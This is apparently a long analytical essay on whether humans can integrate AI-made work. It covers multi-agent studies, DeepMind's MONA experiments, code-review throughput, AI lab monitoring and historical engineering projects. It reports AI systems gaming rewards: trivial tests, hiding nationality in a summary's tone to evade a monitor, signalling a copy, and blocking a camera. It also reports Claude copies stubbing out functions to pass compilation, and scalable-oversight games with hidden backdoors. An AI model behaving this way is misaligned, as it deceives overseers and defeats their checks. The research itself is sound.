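Hand-picked tasks can't show how often dividing the work helps. In December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT published a broader comparison of language-model agents, models that can use tools and act over several steps. They tested 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement, and tried to give each arrangement the same computing budget. In one arrangement, a single agent did everything. In the others, several agents worked independently, followed a central coordinator, discussed the task as equals, or combined central coordination with discussion.

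The best arrangement depended on the task. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored about 81 percent higher than a single agent. Agents could study revenue, costs and market trends separately, and the coordinator could then combine their findings. On web search, discussion among equals improved scores by about 9 percent, while central coordination gave almost no gain. On planning how to craft objects in the game *Minecraft*, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Each crafting step uses up materials and changes what is possible next, so the agents had little to do in parallel. They used part of a limited budget on messages that a single agent could have used for thinking.

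Kim and colleagues estimated that independent agents amplified errors about 17-fold compared with a single agent, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them about fourfold. A coordinator that checks results before combining them therefore removes much of the added error, but not all of it. Financial analysis was easy to split, and having a coordinator join the results helped. The *Minecraft* task was hard to split because it had few independent parts, and no way of joining the results could make up for that.

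In machine design, teams can test motors and batteries in parallel once they know the voltage, but they may have to settle the voltage, motor size and frame weight in sequence. The study therefore supports the earlier suggestion to give tightly coupled tasks to one designer.

The study also found that adding agents tended to help little once a single agent scored above about 45 percent. This matters less to someone who divides a task for safety and may accept a lower score. The study covered 180 combinations but did not test whether weak agents could manage a task as hard as a pivotal design.

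### An AI that plans one step ahead

These experiments all limited what workers saw or how long they worked. A project can also limit how far ahead training encourages an AI to plan, and leave planning beyond that to people. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *MONA*. Shah, who had defended AI workers in the dispute over the relay, was the senior researcher.

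In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that lead to a high total reward over the whole task. At each step it maximises

reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …,

where γ (the Greek letter gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count less. An early action can therefore earn credit for making a later reward easier to get. This is how agents learn to plan, but also how they learn to prepare a trick several steps in advance.

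MONA cuts off everything after the first term and adds an overseer's judgement:

reward now + approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see beforehand why they should help. Real-world events after the action must not affect the approval. The overseer can take a long time to decide, and could even organise a prediction market or a research project during training.

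In the first experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The researchers rewarded correct tests but didn't check whether the tests covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which even a bad program could pass. It got high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, it got lower rewards but wrote much better programs. Both versions received the same feedback, so the difference came only from how many future steps the training took into account.

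In the second test, the same model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, it wrote approvingly of a very low ratio of debt to income. For an English teacher with the same figures, it wrote that the extremely low margin needed careful consideration. The model then based its decision on the tone, and the monitor detected almost nothing. Under MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality, and the model did about as well as possible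 without that information.

This experiment illustrates the worry that harmless parts can make a harmful whole. Someone who read only the summary would have found a reasonable remark about a small margin, and someone who read the decision would have found that it followed from the summary. The unwanted behaviour lay in how the two steps fitted together. MONA removed the reward for learning this behaviour but didn't help anyone detect it.

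The third test used a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent got one point for each box it pushed into the hole, and the camera ended the game when it saw the first box go in. An agent with enough foresight learned to block the camera with a box and score twice. A MONA agent pushed in one box, as the researchers wanted.

Farquhar and colleagues used the grid to test what happens when the overseer's foresight is poor. They started with perfect approval, calculated from the behaviour they wanted, and added increasing amounts of random error. An agent planning one step ahead completed the task less reliably as the error grew. They could compensate by letting the agent plan further ahead on its own, but beyond some distance it began to block the camera. Even with large errors, they could find a planning distance at which the agent did well without cheating.

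This is a fairly concrete example of the trade-off between foresight and safety in human-led joining. If people can't tell which choice will lead to a better machine, they can let the planner look further ahead, and it may do useful work before it becomes able to cheat. In a small grid, researchers can try every distance and see where the cheating starts. Engineers working on a new machine would have to guess where it starts, because the cheating that matters most is the kind they can't easily recognise.

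Approval based on results brought the problem back. In a variant of the loan test, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and judged the summary by how good the copy's loan decision was. The model being trained quickly learned to signal to the copy through its tone. This limits the earlier idea that tests can replace foresight. Engineers can still test a finished part and reject it if it fails, but if they train the planner on the results, they again reward it for parts that exploit weaknesses in the tests or the surrounding components.

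MONA has other limits. The agent still has a reason to make a single action look better than it is, for example by writing a program that recognises the known test cases and prints the expected answers. It may also have picked up bad long-range habits before this training, and it won't learn moves like AlphaGo's move 37. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the method for future systems with abilities far beyond people's, and think better monitoring is enough for present ones. Their tests with language models had only two steps each, so they don't show how well approval would guide a design through thousands.

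The researchers supplied the steps in all three tests, and the overseer had to judge how each step would serve the rest of the task. MONA therefore makes joining safer but not easier. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step that an overseer can evaluate accurately. If that step is a single gear rather than a whole gearbox, the overseer has to take account of gears that nobody has designed yet when approving each one.

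## Measurements of how fast and how well people check AI work

The figure of 50 integration choices a day was an assumption. Measurements of human throughput come mostly from software, where people already receive more AI-made work than they can easily check. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that AI agents make through the public interface of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

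Programmers who want to change a shared program submit a pull request, which is a package of proposed edits. Colleagues read, comment on and approve the request, and someone then merges the edits into the program. Each approval is a kind of integration choice, because the reviewer has to decide whether a new piece fits the existing ones.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. By the end of the period studied, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90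 percent of all pull requests as AI-made.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with, and the way they reviewed changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
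| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, so the number with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold even though their share fell. The number of reviewers grew almost as much, so the average reviewer did only about 10 percent more commented reviews while facing twice the load. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

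The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, which should have given reviewers more to comment on, so they were probably reading less closely. Silent approvals alone wouldn't show this, because a reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to add.

AI-made changes also took longer to review. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-made ones drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the merge, though much of that time may have been waiting rather than reading. Among changes that received a commented review, the slowest tenth at first took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That cutoff rose to a peak of 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes skipped this kind of review, not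 because people reviewed faster.

Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and the merge rate stayed nearly flat. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-made change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the human comments had been adding little, but it is weaker than it looks because reversals count only faults that someone noticed and chose to undo. He and colleagues note that their measures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The merge rate is an even weaker sign of quality once reviewers approve changes more readily.

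Studies of other software projects show a similar shift, though their findings differ in detail. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-made code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no such difference. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-made pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, received no review. AI agents wrote most of the reviews that did take place, and the people involved were often steering an agent rather than judging the code themselves.

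### How fast careful checking goes

The company's figures measure how much checking people did, but not how much they could have done. Older studies of code inspection give a rough idea of how much is possible. In 2009 Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analysed several hundred small programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. They found that reviews were effective at 200 lines an hour or less, a pace at which developers caught nearly two-thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code.

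Checking a 61-line change takes about 18 minutes at 200 lines an hour. Someone who did nothing else for eight hours could check 26 such changes, about half the assumed 50. Checking 10,000 would take one person about 380 working days.

The same rate may explain why the company let so many changes through. In early 2025 the average developer changed 5,246 lines a month, which a colleague could inspect in about 26 hours. By April 2026 the average was 12,505 lines, or about 63 hours. If every line had needed one careful human reading, reviewing would have grown from about 16 percent of developers' working time to about 39 percent, using up much of the time AI had saved them.

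### Why more parts don't mean more finished products

Checking is one of several human jobs between a piece of code and a finished program. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the gain from AI remains after these jobs. It studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. Developers using all the newest kinds of tool produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users receive.

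Demirer and colleagues explain this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other, and 0 would mean that it can't do so at all. In a simplified version with equal weights (an invented assumption), the output of a stage is

(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the AI-made material coming in, H is the human effort at that stage, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21 percent. Making A unlimited raises it by only 26 percent, while doubling both A and H doubles the output.

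This is a problem for the argument that people haven't built a pivotal machine only because they lack labour. AI can supply labour for the parts, but after the first doubling, more parts hardly speed up the project unless people can also join them faster. But the measurements don't prove that human checking causes the whole loss. Some of the extra code may be experiments that nobody meant to release. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use, so some of the extra programs may not have been worth finishing.

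### How often people step in at the AI companies

AI companies organize some of their own research much as the defenders of human-led joining propose, with agents doing a large share of the labour and people choosing the direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Over the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

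A large design would need many such interventions. In the earlier example, each of 10,000 integration choices rested on a year of one engineer's work. If a year has 2,000 working hours and agents do the work in six-hour tasks, there are about 3.3 million tasks. One intervention in half of them comes to about 1.7 million, on top of the 10,000 choices. At 50 a day each, 1,000 engineers could handle these in about seven weeks, since most concern a single part and different people can work on them in parallel. So the interventions require a large staff but don't necessarily delay the project much. The assumed rate of 50 a day is very uncertain here too, because an intervention might be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging.

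Anthropic's figures suggest people are stepping in less over time. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February 2026. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the figure on internal messages and documents, and rated no area of the work as fully autonomous. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, most employees had said they could fully delegate no more than 20 percent of their work.

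People can supervise AI agents without reading all of their work. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks each action before it happens, and a second system reviews the records afterwards. This second system flags about 100,000 records a week for more automated review, which passes about 50 of them to people. People therefore see roughly one flagged record in 2,000, so the arrangement works only if the automated systems pick the right ones.

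Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also says that staff correct or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago. This could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes or that busy people notice fewer of them. Anthropic's measure of success can't show which, because another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic.

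All these figures come from companies describing their own products. Even people with no product to sell can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 randomized trial, Joel Becker and colleagues found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but thought it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is still a good reason to prefer records of work over people's impressions.

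### How many faults people miss

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pair tended to gain when the person was better at the task than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. The pair also lost on tasks that required a decision and did better on tasks that involved creating something. These results are discouraging because hopes for human checking often rest on the pair doing better than either alone, and integration choices are decisions. However, the experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's.

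Earlier evidence supports the other side. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who discussed difficult questions with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had done without it. The two results are compatible if people in that experiment could tell fairly well when the assistant was wrong. An engineer choosing among proposals from a weak planner may be able to tell this for familiar parts, but probably not for a part that depends on physics the engineer doesn't know.

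Checking an answer can also make a person too sure of it, since someone who looks for support for a plausible proposal will usually find some. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. After researching its answers online, they became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, most of whom said they initially trusted AI-made pull requests less than human-made ones. They also said they were more likely to withhold approval from AI-made ones if they still had doubts. This is hard to reconcile with the company where half of all pull requests got a silent approval, but the survey relied on self-reports, which may not match what people do. Reviewers can also distrust AI in general and still approve a reasonable-looking change after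 reviewing many others that day.

Part of the difficulty is that AI makes poor work look careful. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers of academic papers used to treat clear and thorough prose as a sign of careful work. This was harmless while such prose took effort to produce, but now every author can have it. Engineers checking AI-made parts would lose a similar cue, because a neat drawing and 30 pages of calculations would no longer show that anyone had thought hard about the design.

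Experts miss a lot even when they have more than a few minutes to review. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Two human reviewers of the same paper overlapped on only 3.4 percent of their points. If both had drawn independently from the same pool of points worth making, each would have found less than a tenth of it. This is not an error rate, because reviewers have different specialties and many of their points are matters of taste. But the scientists also judged 81.8 percent of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct, so the human reviewers had left out many valid criticisms.

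*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26 in which 34.4 percent of authors whose papers were under review thought the AI review raised important points missing from the human reviews, and 37.6 percent disagreed.

Anthropic examined past failures of its website and estimated that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. Its engineers had missed all the bugs behind these failures, and the estimate suggests that the automated review would also have missed the other two-thirds. The engineers' miss rate can't be calculated from this, because nobody counted the bugs they did catch.

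People can also choose the wrong next step. Anthropic picked 129 moments in which one of its researchers had gone off on an unproductive path, and showed various models the work up to that point. A Claude model that could see how each session ended judged that Mythos Preview, one of the company's strongest models, proposed a better next step than the researcher in 64 percent of cases. Since Anthropic chose moments where people had done badly, the result doesn't show how often people choose badly. It does show that a planner can sometimes propose a better step that a skilled person missed, but Mythos Preview is much stronger than a weak planner is supposed to be.

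### When the checker is weaker than the designer

Ordinary mistakes are easier to find than flaws that a more capable designer has hidden on purpose. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) treated this kind of checking as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI system. They rated AI models in four games (Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames) with Elo scores, which are used in chess to predict who will win. In Backdoor Code, the overseer must find a vulnerability that the other side has put in a program.

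They also studied chains of overseers, in which a trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next checker. In a later version of the paper, they estimated how often this succeeds when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. The rate was 51.7 percent in Debate, but only 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. In those last three games, the overseers did little better than a chess player facing an opponent rated 400 points higher, who scores about 9 percent.

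Every player in these experiments was an AI, and the stronger side was trying to win. People joining parts from limited and mostly honest systems should do far better. Engels and colleagues also found that skill at a game stops rising once a player is capable enough, because being cleverer brings no further gain. This favours people checking simple properties, such as the diameter of a shaft. A superhuman designer can do little to get a faulty shaft past a check with good calipers, but it might have plenty of room to hide a flaw in 5,000 lines of control software.

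### One missed error in a thousand

Suppose that people make 10,000 integration choices and that one in 1,000 leaves behind a serious error that nobody catches. This rate of 0.1 percent would be very good by the standards above. The finished design still contains 10 errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that it contains none is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. To have an even chance of no errors, people would have to bring the rate down to about 1 in 14,000.

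The rate at which errors get through depends on both how often the proposals are wrong and how often people fail to notice. If 1 percent of AI proposals contain a serious error, people must catch 90 percent of these to reach the 0.1 percent in the example. The developers in Kemerer and Paulk's study caught a little over half of their coding defects. If each careful reading catches half of the remaining errors, four readings by different people bring the rate down to 0.06 percent. Seven readings leave an average of 0.8 errors in the whole design and give a 46 percent chance of none. At 18 minutes each, seven readings of every proposal take about 2,700 working days of labour.

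Like votes, repeated readings help much less when the readers share a blind spot. Errors can also share a cause, which makes their total vary more. If the 10 expected errors came in groups of 10, each group from one misunderstanding, a project would have one group on average and a 37 percent chance of no errors. But any project with errors would have at least 10 related ones, and a single test might reveal all of them or none.

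Rework doesn't necessarily add errors to the finished machine. If ρ is 0.9, people make 100,000 choices instead of 10,000, but only the last version of each choice remains in the machine. The average stays at 10 errors as long as people check the tenth version of a part as carefully as the first. The silent approvals at the software company suggest that they might check later versions less carefully.

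A design can also survive some errors. Safety margins make many of them harmless, and tests of larger assemblies will catch others. If those tests catch 90 percent of the 10 errors, one remains on average. The reviewers of a pivotal machine can therefore be imperfect, as long as later tests catch the kinds of error they miss.

### From code to machines

Reviewing code resembles joining parts of a machine because in both, a person judges a piece that someone else made, needs to know a good deal about the surrounding pieces, and can easily overlook an interaction between two of them. The age of the existing system may also matter. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in codebases begun since 2022 but by only about 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain may have been due to chance. Older code often has more hidden dependencies, which may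 explain the difference, but the newer codebases also used more modern technology.

The most important difference is that programmers can easily undo their choices. Demirer and colleagues describe each saved set of changes as reversible, and a developer can often remove a faulty one in minutes. An engineer who finds that a cast metal housing is the wrong shape may need a new mould. The flat reversal rate at the software company is therefore less reassuring for hardware, because it shows that people can tolerate some mistakes when they can correct them after release. People who port existing software, such as the JavaScript runner Bun, can also compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's, while designers of a new kind of machine have no old version to use for comparison.

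Code also contains nearly everything that determines what a program does, so a patient reader can find most faults in it. A drawing doesn't show a crack inside a casting or how a seal will behave after a year in the cold. But small deviations matter less in machines than in code. A shaft 0.01 millimetres too thick will often work, while one wrong character can stop a program from running.

Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over to other fields, and the review times may not either. For a physical part, reading the drawing may take 18 minutes, while testing whether the part works may take three days. One engineer could then supervise many tests at once, and the number of test rigs would limit the project more than people's reading speed.

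## Case reports of large designs joined under human direction

Unlike review speeds, whole projects show how long people need to turn thousands of parts into something that works. The evidence so far suggests the hypothesis that human-led joining is fast when an existing specification or an automatic check determines most of the choices, and slow when people have to work out a new architecture. The Apollo spacecraft, the Boeing 787 airliner, a large mathematics project and an AI-made rewrite of a computer program provide a rough test of this hypothesis.

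### Boards that approved changes one at a time

By the late 1950s, some of the new American missiles were failing more than half the time. In *The Secret of Apollo*, a history of how the US and Europe managed their space projects, Johnson attributes many of these failures to interactions between parts. For example, a rocket engine shakes the whole vehicle and can break an electrical connection designed by people who never worked on engines. Engineers responded with change control, a rule that nobody may alter a part until others have considered the effects elsewhere. They combined it with configuration management, which keeps an exact record of the current design. Managers then demanded cost and schedule estimates with every engineering change.

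NASA adopted these methods for Apollo, which employed about 300,000 people at 20,000 contractors and 200 universities. According to *Moonport*, a history of the launch facilities, the programme's 1964 configuration management manual followed Air Force procedures. NASA also documented interfaces at different levels. Level A documents covered boundaries between two NASA centres, such as the one between Houston's command module and the service structure at the launch site. Level B documents covered boundaries within a single centre.

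For the spacecraft, panels dealt with crew procedures, all computer programs, and minor hardware changes early in development. A Configuration Control Board dealt with larger hardware changes, all hardware changes after delivery, and any software or procedure change that could affect schedules or missions. NASA reports that this board met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969. It considered 1,697 changes, approved 1,341 and rejected 356.

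The board handled about 19 changes per meeting and 68 per month. At the monthly rate, the 10,000 integration choices in the earlier example would take 12 years. If the board had met every working day and kept up the same number per meeting, it would have needed a little over two years, but its members had other jobs and engineers had to prepare each case.

NASA considered the rejection rate low and attributed it to earlier review of the proposals, so much of the selection happened before the board met. The board approved 79 percent of the proposals, which means each decision conveyed at most about 0.74 bits of information, and all 1,697 together at most about 1,260 bits. This count also leaves out the panels' decisions and the original design of the spacecraft. Most of the board's work was revising an existing design.

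Even small choices could go through several levels of management. *Race with the Decade* describes a dispute about the protection of a cable while NASA was reviewing fire hazards in the spacecraft. A representative of a materials board in Houston questioned the decision. George Low, the spacecraft programme manager, replied that the most senior Apollo managers at NASA and the contractor had already made it, and that the materials board could only recommend. He then required his own board to assess every deviation and send it to Washington for final review. Each extra level of review can catch a mistake, but it also adds to serial depth.

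*Delays in Apollo CSM and LM delivery dates* records that Low rejected the board's changes as an excuse for the contractors' late delivery of spacecraft. He called the excuse "not valid" because the board had approved only essential changes. For some early spacecraft, it had agreed to accept only changes needed for flight safety. Low was defending his own board, but the policy is a sensible way to limit rework. A project can use it only once it has a design that it could accept without further improvement.

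Tracking changes may not take many people. *The Secret of Apollo (review)* reports that the director of NASA's centre in Houston had heard that configuration management required one extra person for every manufacturing worker. The programme's managers answered that the Minuteman missile had needed only one per hundred. The lower figure came from people who wanted to introduce the system, and it may not include the time engineers spent preparing and judging changes.

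### When nobody can direct the joining

Boeing divided the design of the 787 among its suppliers, and problems with integrating their work delayed the first delivery by more than three years. Boeing had been designing airliners for decades, but that experience evidently didn't make the parts of this one easy to join. We can't tell from the length of the delay how much of it came from a poor division of the work and how much from the parts themselves.

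Europa, a rocket that several European countries developed together in the 1960s, shows more clearly how joining can fail. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third. Johnson reports that the British stage was relatively mature and passed its own tests. But every flight that involved more than one stage failed, all but one because of a problem at an interface. The fourth consecutive failure came in July 1969.

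Some of these problems were very simple, while others, such as the electrical interactions when the British and French stages separated, were harder to foresee. When the German and Italian teams first connected their portions of the rocket, the diameters of the connecting rings didn't match. This integration choice was easy to check, since anyone with both drawings could have compared two numbers. However, the organisation in charge could neither award contracts nor direct the technical work, and its member states gave it as little data as they could.

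A project that shows each AI system only its own brief, as suggested earlier, must still give the people joining the parts access to every part and the authority to send work back. Europa's coordinators had neither, and a committee set up to deal with interfaces couldn't make up for it.

Even a well-directed project can miss an interaction. Ranger 6, an American probe, failed as it approached the Moon. Investigators traced the fault to propellant that had burned outside the rocket's first stage three days earlier and shorted some poorly covered electrical pins. The pins were in a connector between the rocket and the ground equipment, but the circuit also ran to the probe. An inspector who looked only at the probe would have had no reason to examine that connector.

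### Twenty-two million questions with an automatic check

The mathematician Terence Tao and his collaborators began the Equational Theories Project in September 2024. They studied magmas, which are sets with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the same set. The whole numbers with addition are one example. An equational law is a rule the operation may obey, such as x + y = y + x. For each ordered pair among 4,694 simple laws, they asked whether every magma that obeys the first law must also obey the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

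More than fifty contributors, using various programs, answered all of the project's questions by 14 April 2025. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues explain in *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) that earlier online collaborations in mathematics had relied on human moderators to review contributions, which would have been impossible on this scale, so contributors had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. This check was important because many of the informal proofs contained serious errors.

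Most of the questions did not need to be settled separately. For example, if law A implies law B, and B implies C, then A implies C. Shortcuts like this one left 10,657 implications to prove and 586,925 to refute in Lean, less than 3 percent of the total. Refuting an implication takes only one magma that obeys the first law and breaks the second. A program tried every magma with up to four elements and refuted about 13.6 million implications with 524 examples, using 165 hours of processor time.

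The standard methods failed on about two dozen false implications, which needed special constructions. The hardest took several months, and its final Lean proof was more than 4,000 lines long. Lean could check a proof as soon as someone wrote it, but this didn't help anyone think of the construction. A tiny share of the questions therefore took up much of the project's seven months.

People still had to make integration choices, though these choices rarely concerned individual proofs. Organisers proposed tasks, and an automated system made sure that only one contributor claimed each. Maintainers reviewed the shared definitions, because Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. They also reviewed the programs around Lean, where a simple indexing error could have produced many false conjectures and misdirected contributors.

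The maintainers built their own theory of one algebraic structure before realising that Lean's standard library already contained it, and by then they thought replacing it wasn't worth the effort. They also put the initial list of laws into a single file, which became too large. Bolan and colleagues blame the small size of the early maintainer team for poor design choices that were hard to undo, and recommend setting up the team before a project begins. They compare a maintainer's role to that of a senior scientist on a large experiment, who has to understand the whole project but has little time for its details.

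This case is a counterexample to the relocated-optimization objection as a general claim, because contributors and automated theorem provers did the hard search, not the coordinators. The provers are narrow programs that nobody considers dangerous. Contributors had hoped language models would write many of the proofs, but the publicly available models of the time were less effective than these older tools.

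The objection fails here because step 3, which says that parts are good or bad only in relation to other parts, doesn't hold. A valid proof of one implication stays valid whatever anyone proves about the others, so ρ was zero for the proofs themselves. Contributors could work on a few questions without understanding the rest. The organisers had chosen the problem partly because it suited this way of working, and the parts of a machine are rarely so independent.

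### A program rewritten in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program that runs software written in JavaScript. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in the programming language Zig, and by 2026 it had 535,496 lines of Zig code. Many of its crashes and memory leaks came from mistakes that Rust, another language, can prevent automatically. In May 2026 Sumner used AI to translate the whole program into Rust. He supervised about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude running at once, and merged the result after 11 days.

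Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says he faced only two big questions and calls everything else "tactics". The first was whether to translate Bun gradually or all at once. He chose all at once, because an earlier translation had taught him that a gradual one leaves a lot of temporary code behind. The second was how to keep Bun's behaviour and structure the same. He decided on a mechanical translation close to the old code and left improvements in style for later.

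Before any translation started, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how common Zig patterns should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide. Another workflow produced rules for how the new program should manage each piece of memory. Sumner read both sets of rules himself and tried them on three files before applying them to all 1,448. The old program had already settled most of what these design rules needed to cover.

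For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code and two others looked for faults, seeing the changes but not the writer's reasoning. A fourth copy then made corrections. The merged version added just over a million lines, which would take one person about 630 working days to inspect at a careful 200 lines an hour. Sumner read a lot of code, but he spent much of his effort checking whether the AI reviewers were catching the right problems.

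When the process went wrong, Sumner changed the instructions and let the workflow repair the code. At one stage, copies of Claude that had been told to make the code compile replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders and added long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. One such decision affects thousands of pieces of code, so people may get through much more work by choosing rules than by judging each part, as long as the rules suit the parts and someone notices the exceptions.

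The hardest compiler errors arose where the old program was least useful as a guide. Bun's Zig code was one large unit, but Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 units so that it would compile faster. These units couldn't depend on one another in a circle, and his preparations for the split were inadequate. He had to run one workflow to decide where the affected code belonged and another to move it. The repair exposed about 16,000 more errors by his count, although The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the number at about 1,600.

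Bun's existing test suite then settled most of the remaining questions. It didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, and it made nearly 1.4 million checks on one Linux system. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on every platform, and he says nobody had skipped or deleted any tests.

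Even so, users and developers later found 19 faults that the old version didn't have. In one case, a temporary value in the translation reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded the new limit. Another came from an instruction inside a debugging check. Zig always ran the instruction, but Rust removed the whole check from the released version. Most of the 19 faults were, like this one, in code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

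After the merge, Sumner's team completed 11 rounds of AI security review. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, began using the new version on 17 June, about five weeks after the merge. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed tool. On 8 July, Bun's own new release was still only available as a test version.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a reason to present the project favourably. He estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers a year by hand. The AI use before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Even if his estimate is several times too high, the project was still very fast. But it is little evidence that a weak planner could do the same, because Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models available, and let it make many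 of the integration choices.

### How well the hypothesis holds up

| | Apollo spacecraft | Boeing 787 | Equational Theories Project | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people divided | Hardware, software and procedures | Design work among suppliers | 22,028,942 questions | 1,448 files |
| Who made the integration choices | Panels, a board and senior managers | Boeing and its suppliers | Maintainers, for shared definitions and tools | Sumner for the main rules, AI for most details |
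| Number of human choices | 1,697 before the board in two years; others uncounted | Unknown | Uncounted | Two big ones; others uncounted |
| Main check | Expert review and physical tests | Physical tests | Lean | Automated tests and AI review |
| Time | About eight years to the first landing | More than three years late | Seven months | 11 days to the merge |
| What existed at the start | Missile technology, but no lunar spacecraft | Earlier airliners | Exact questions, but few answers | A working program and its tests |

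The two fast projects had automatic checks and the two slow ones didn't, as the hypothesis predicts. But four cases are very weak evidence. There are six ways to choose which two of four projects are fast, so any feature that exactly two of them share has a 1 in 6 chance of matching the fast pair by luck. The fast projects also produced only text, let contributors undo most mistakes in minutes, and took place in the 2020s, so these four cases can't show which of the differences made them fast.

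Comparisons within a single project are more informative because more of the circumstances stay the same. In the Bun port, the new division into units caused unusual trouble, which supports the hypothesis. The Equational Theories Project suggests that the hypothesis needs a correction. All its questions had the same automatic check, but programs answered millions of them in hours and the hardest took people months. An automatic check makes it quick to accept an answer, but finding one is quick only if a program can do the search or someone has already done it. For Bun, Sumner and his colleagues had done most of that search over the previous five years.

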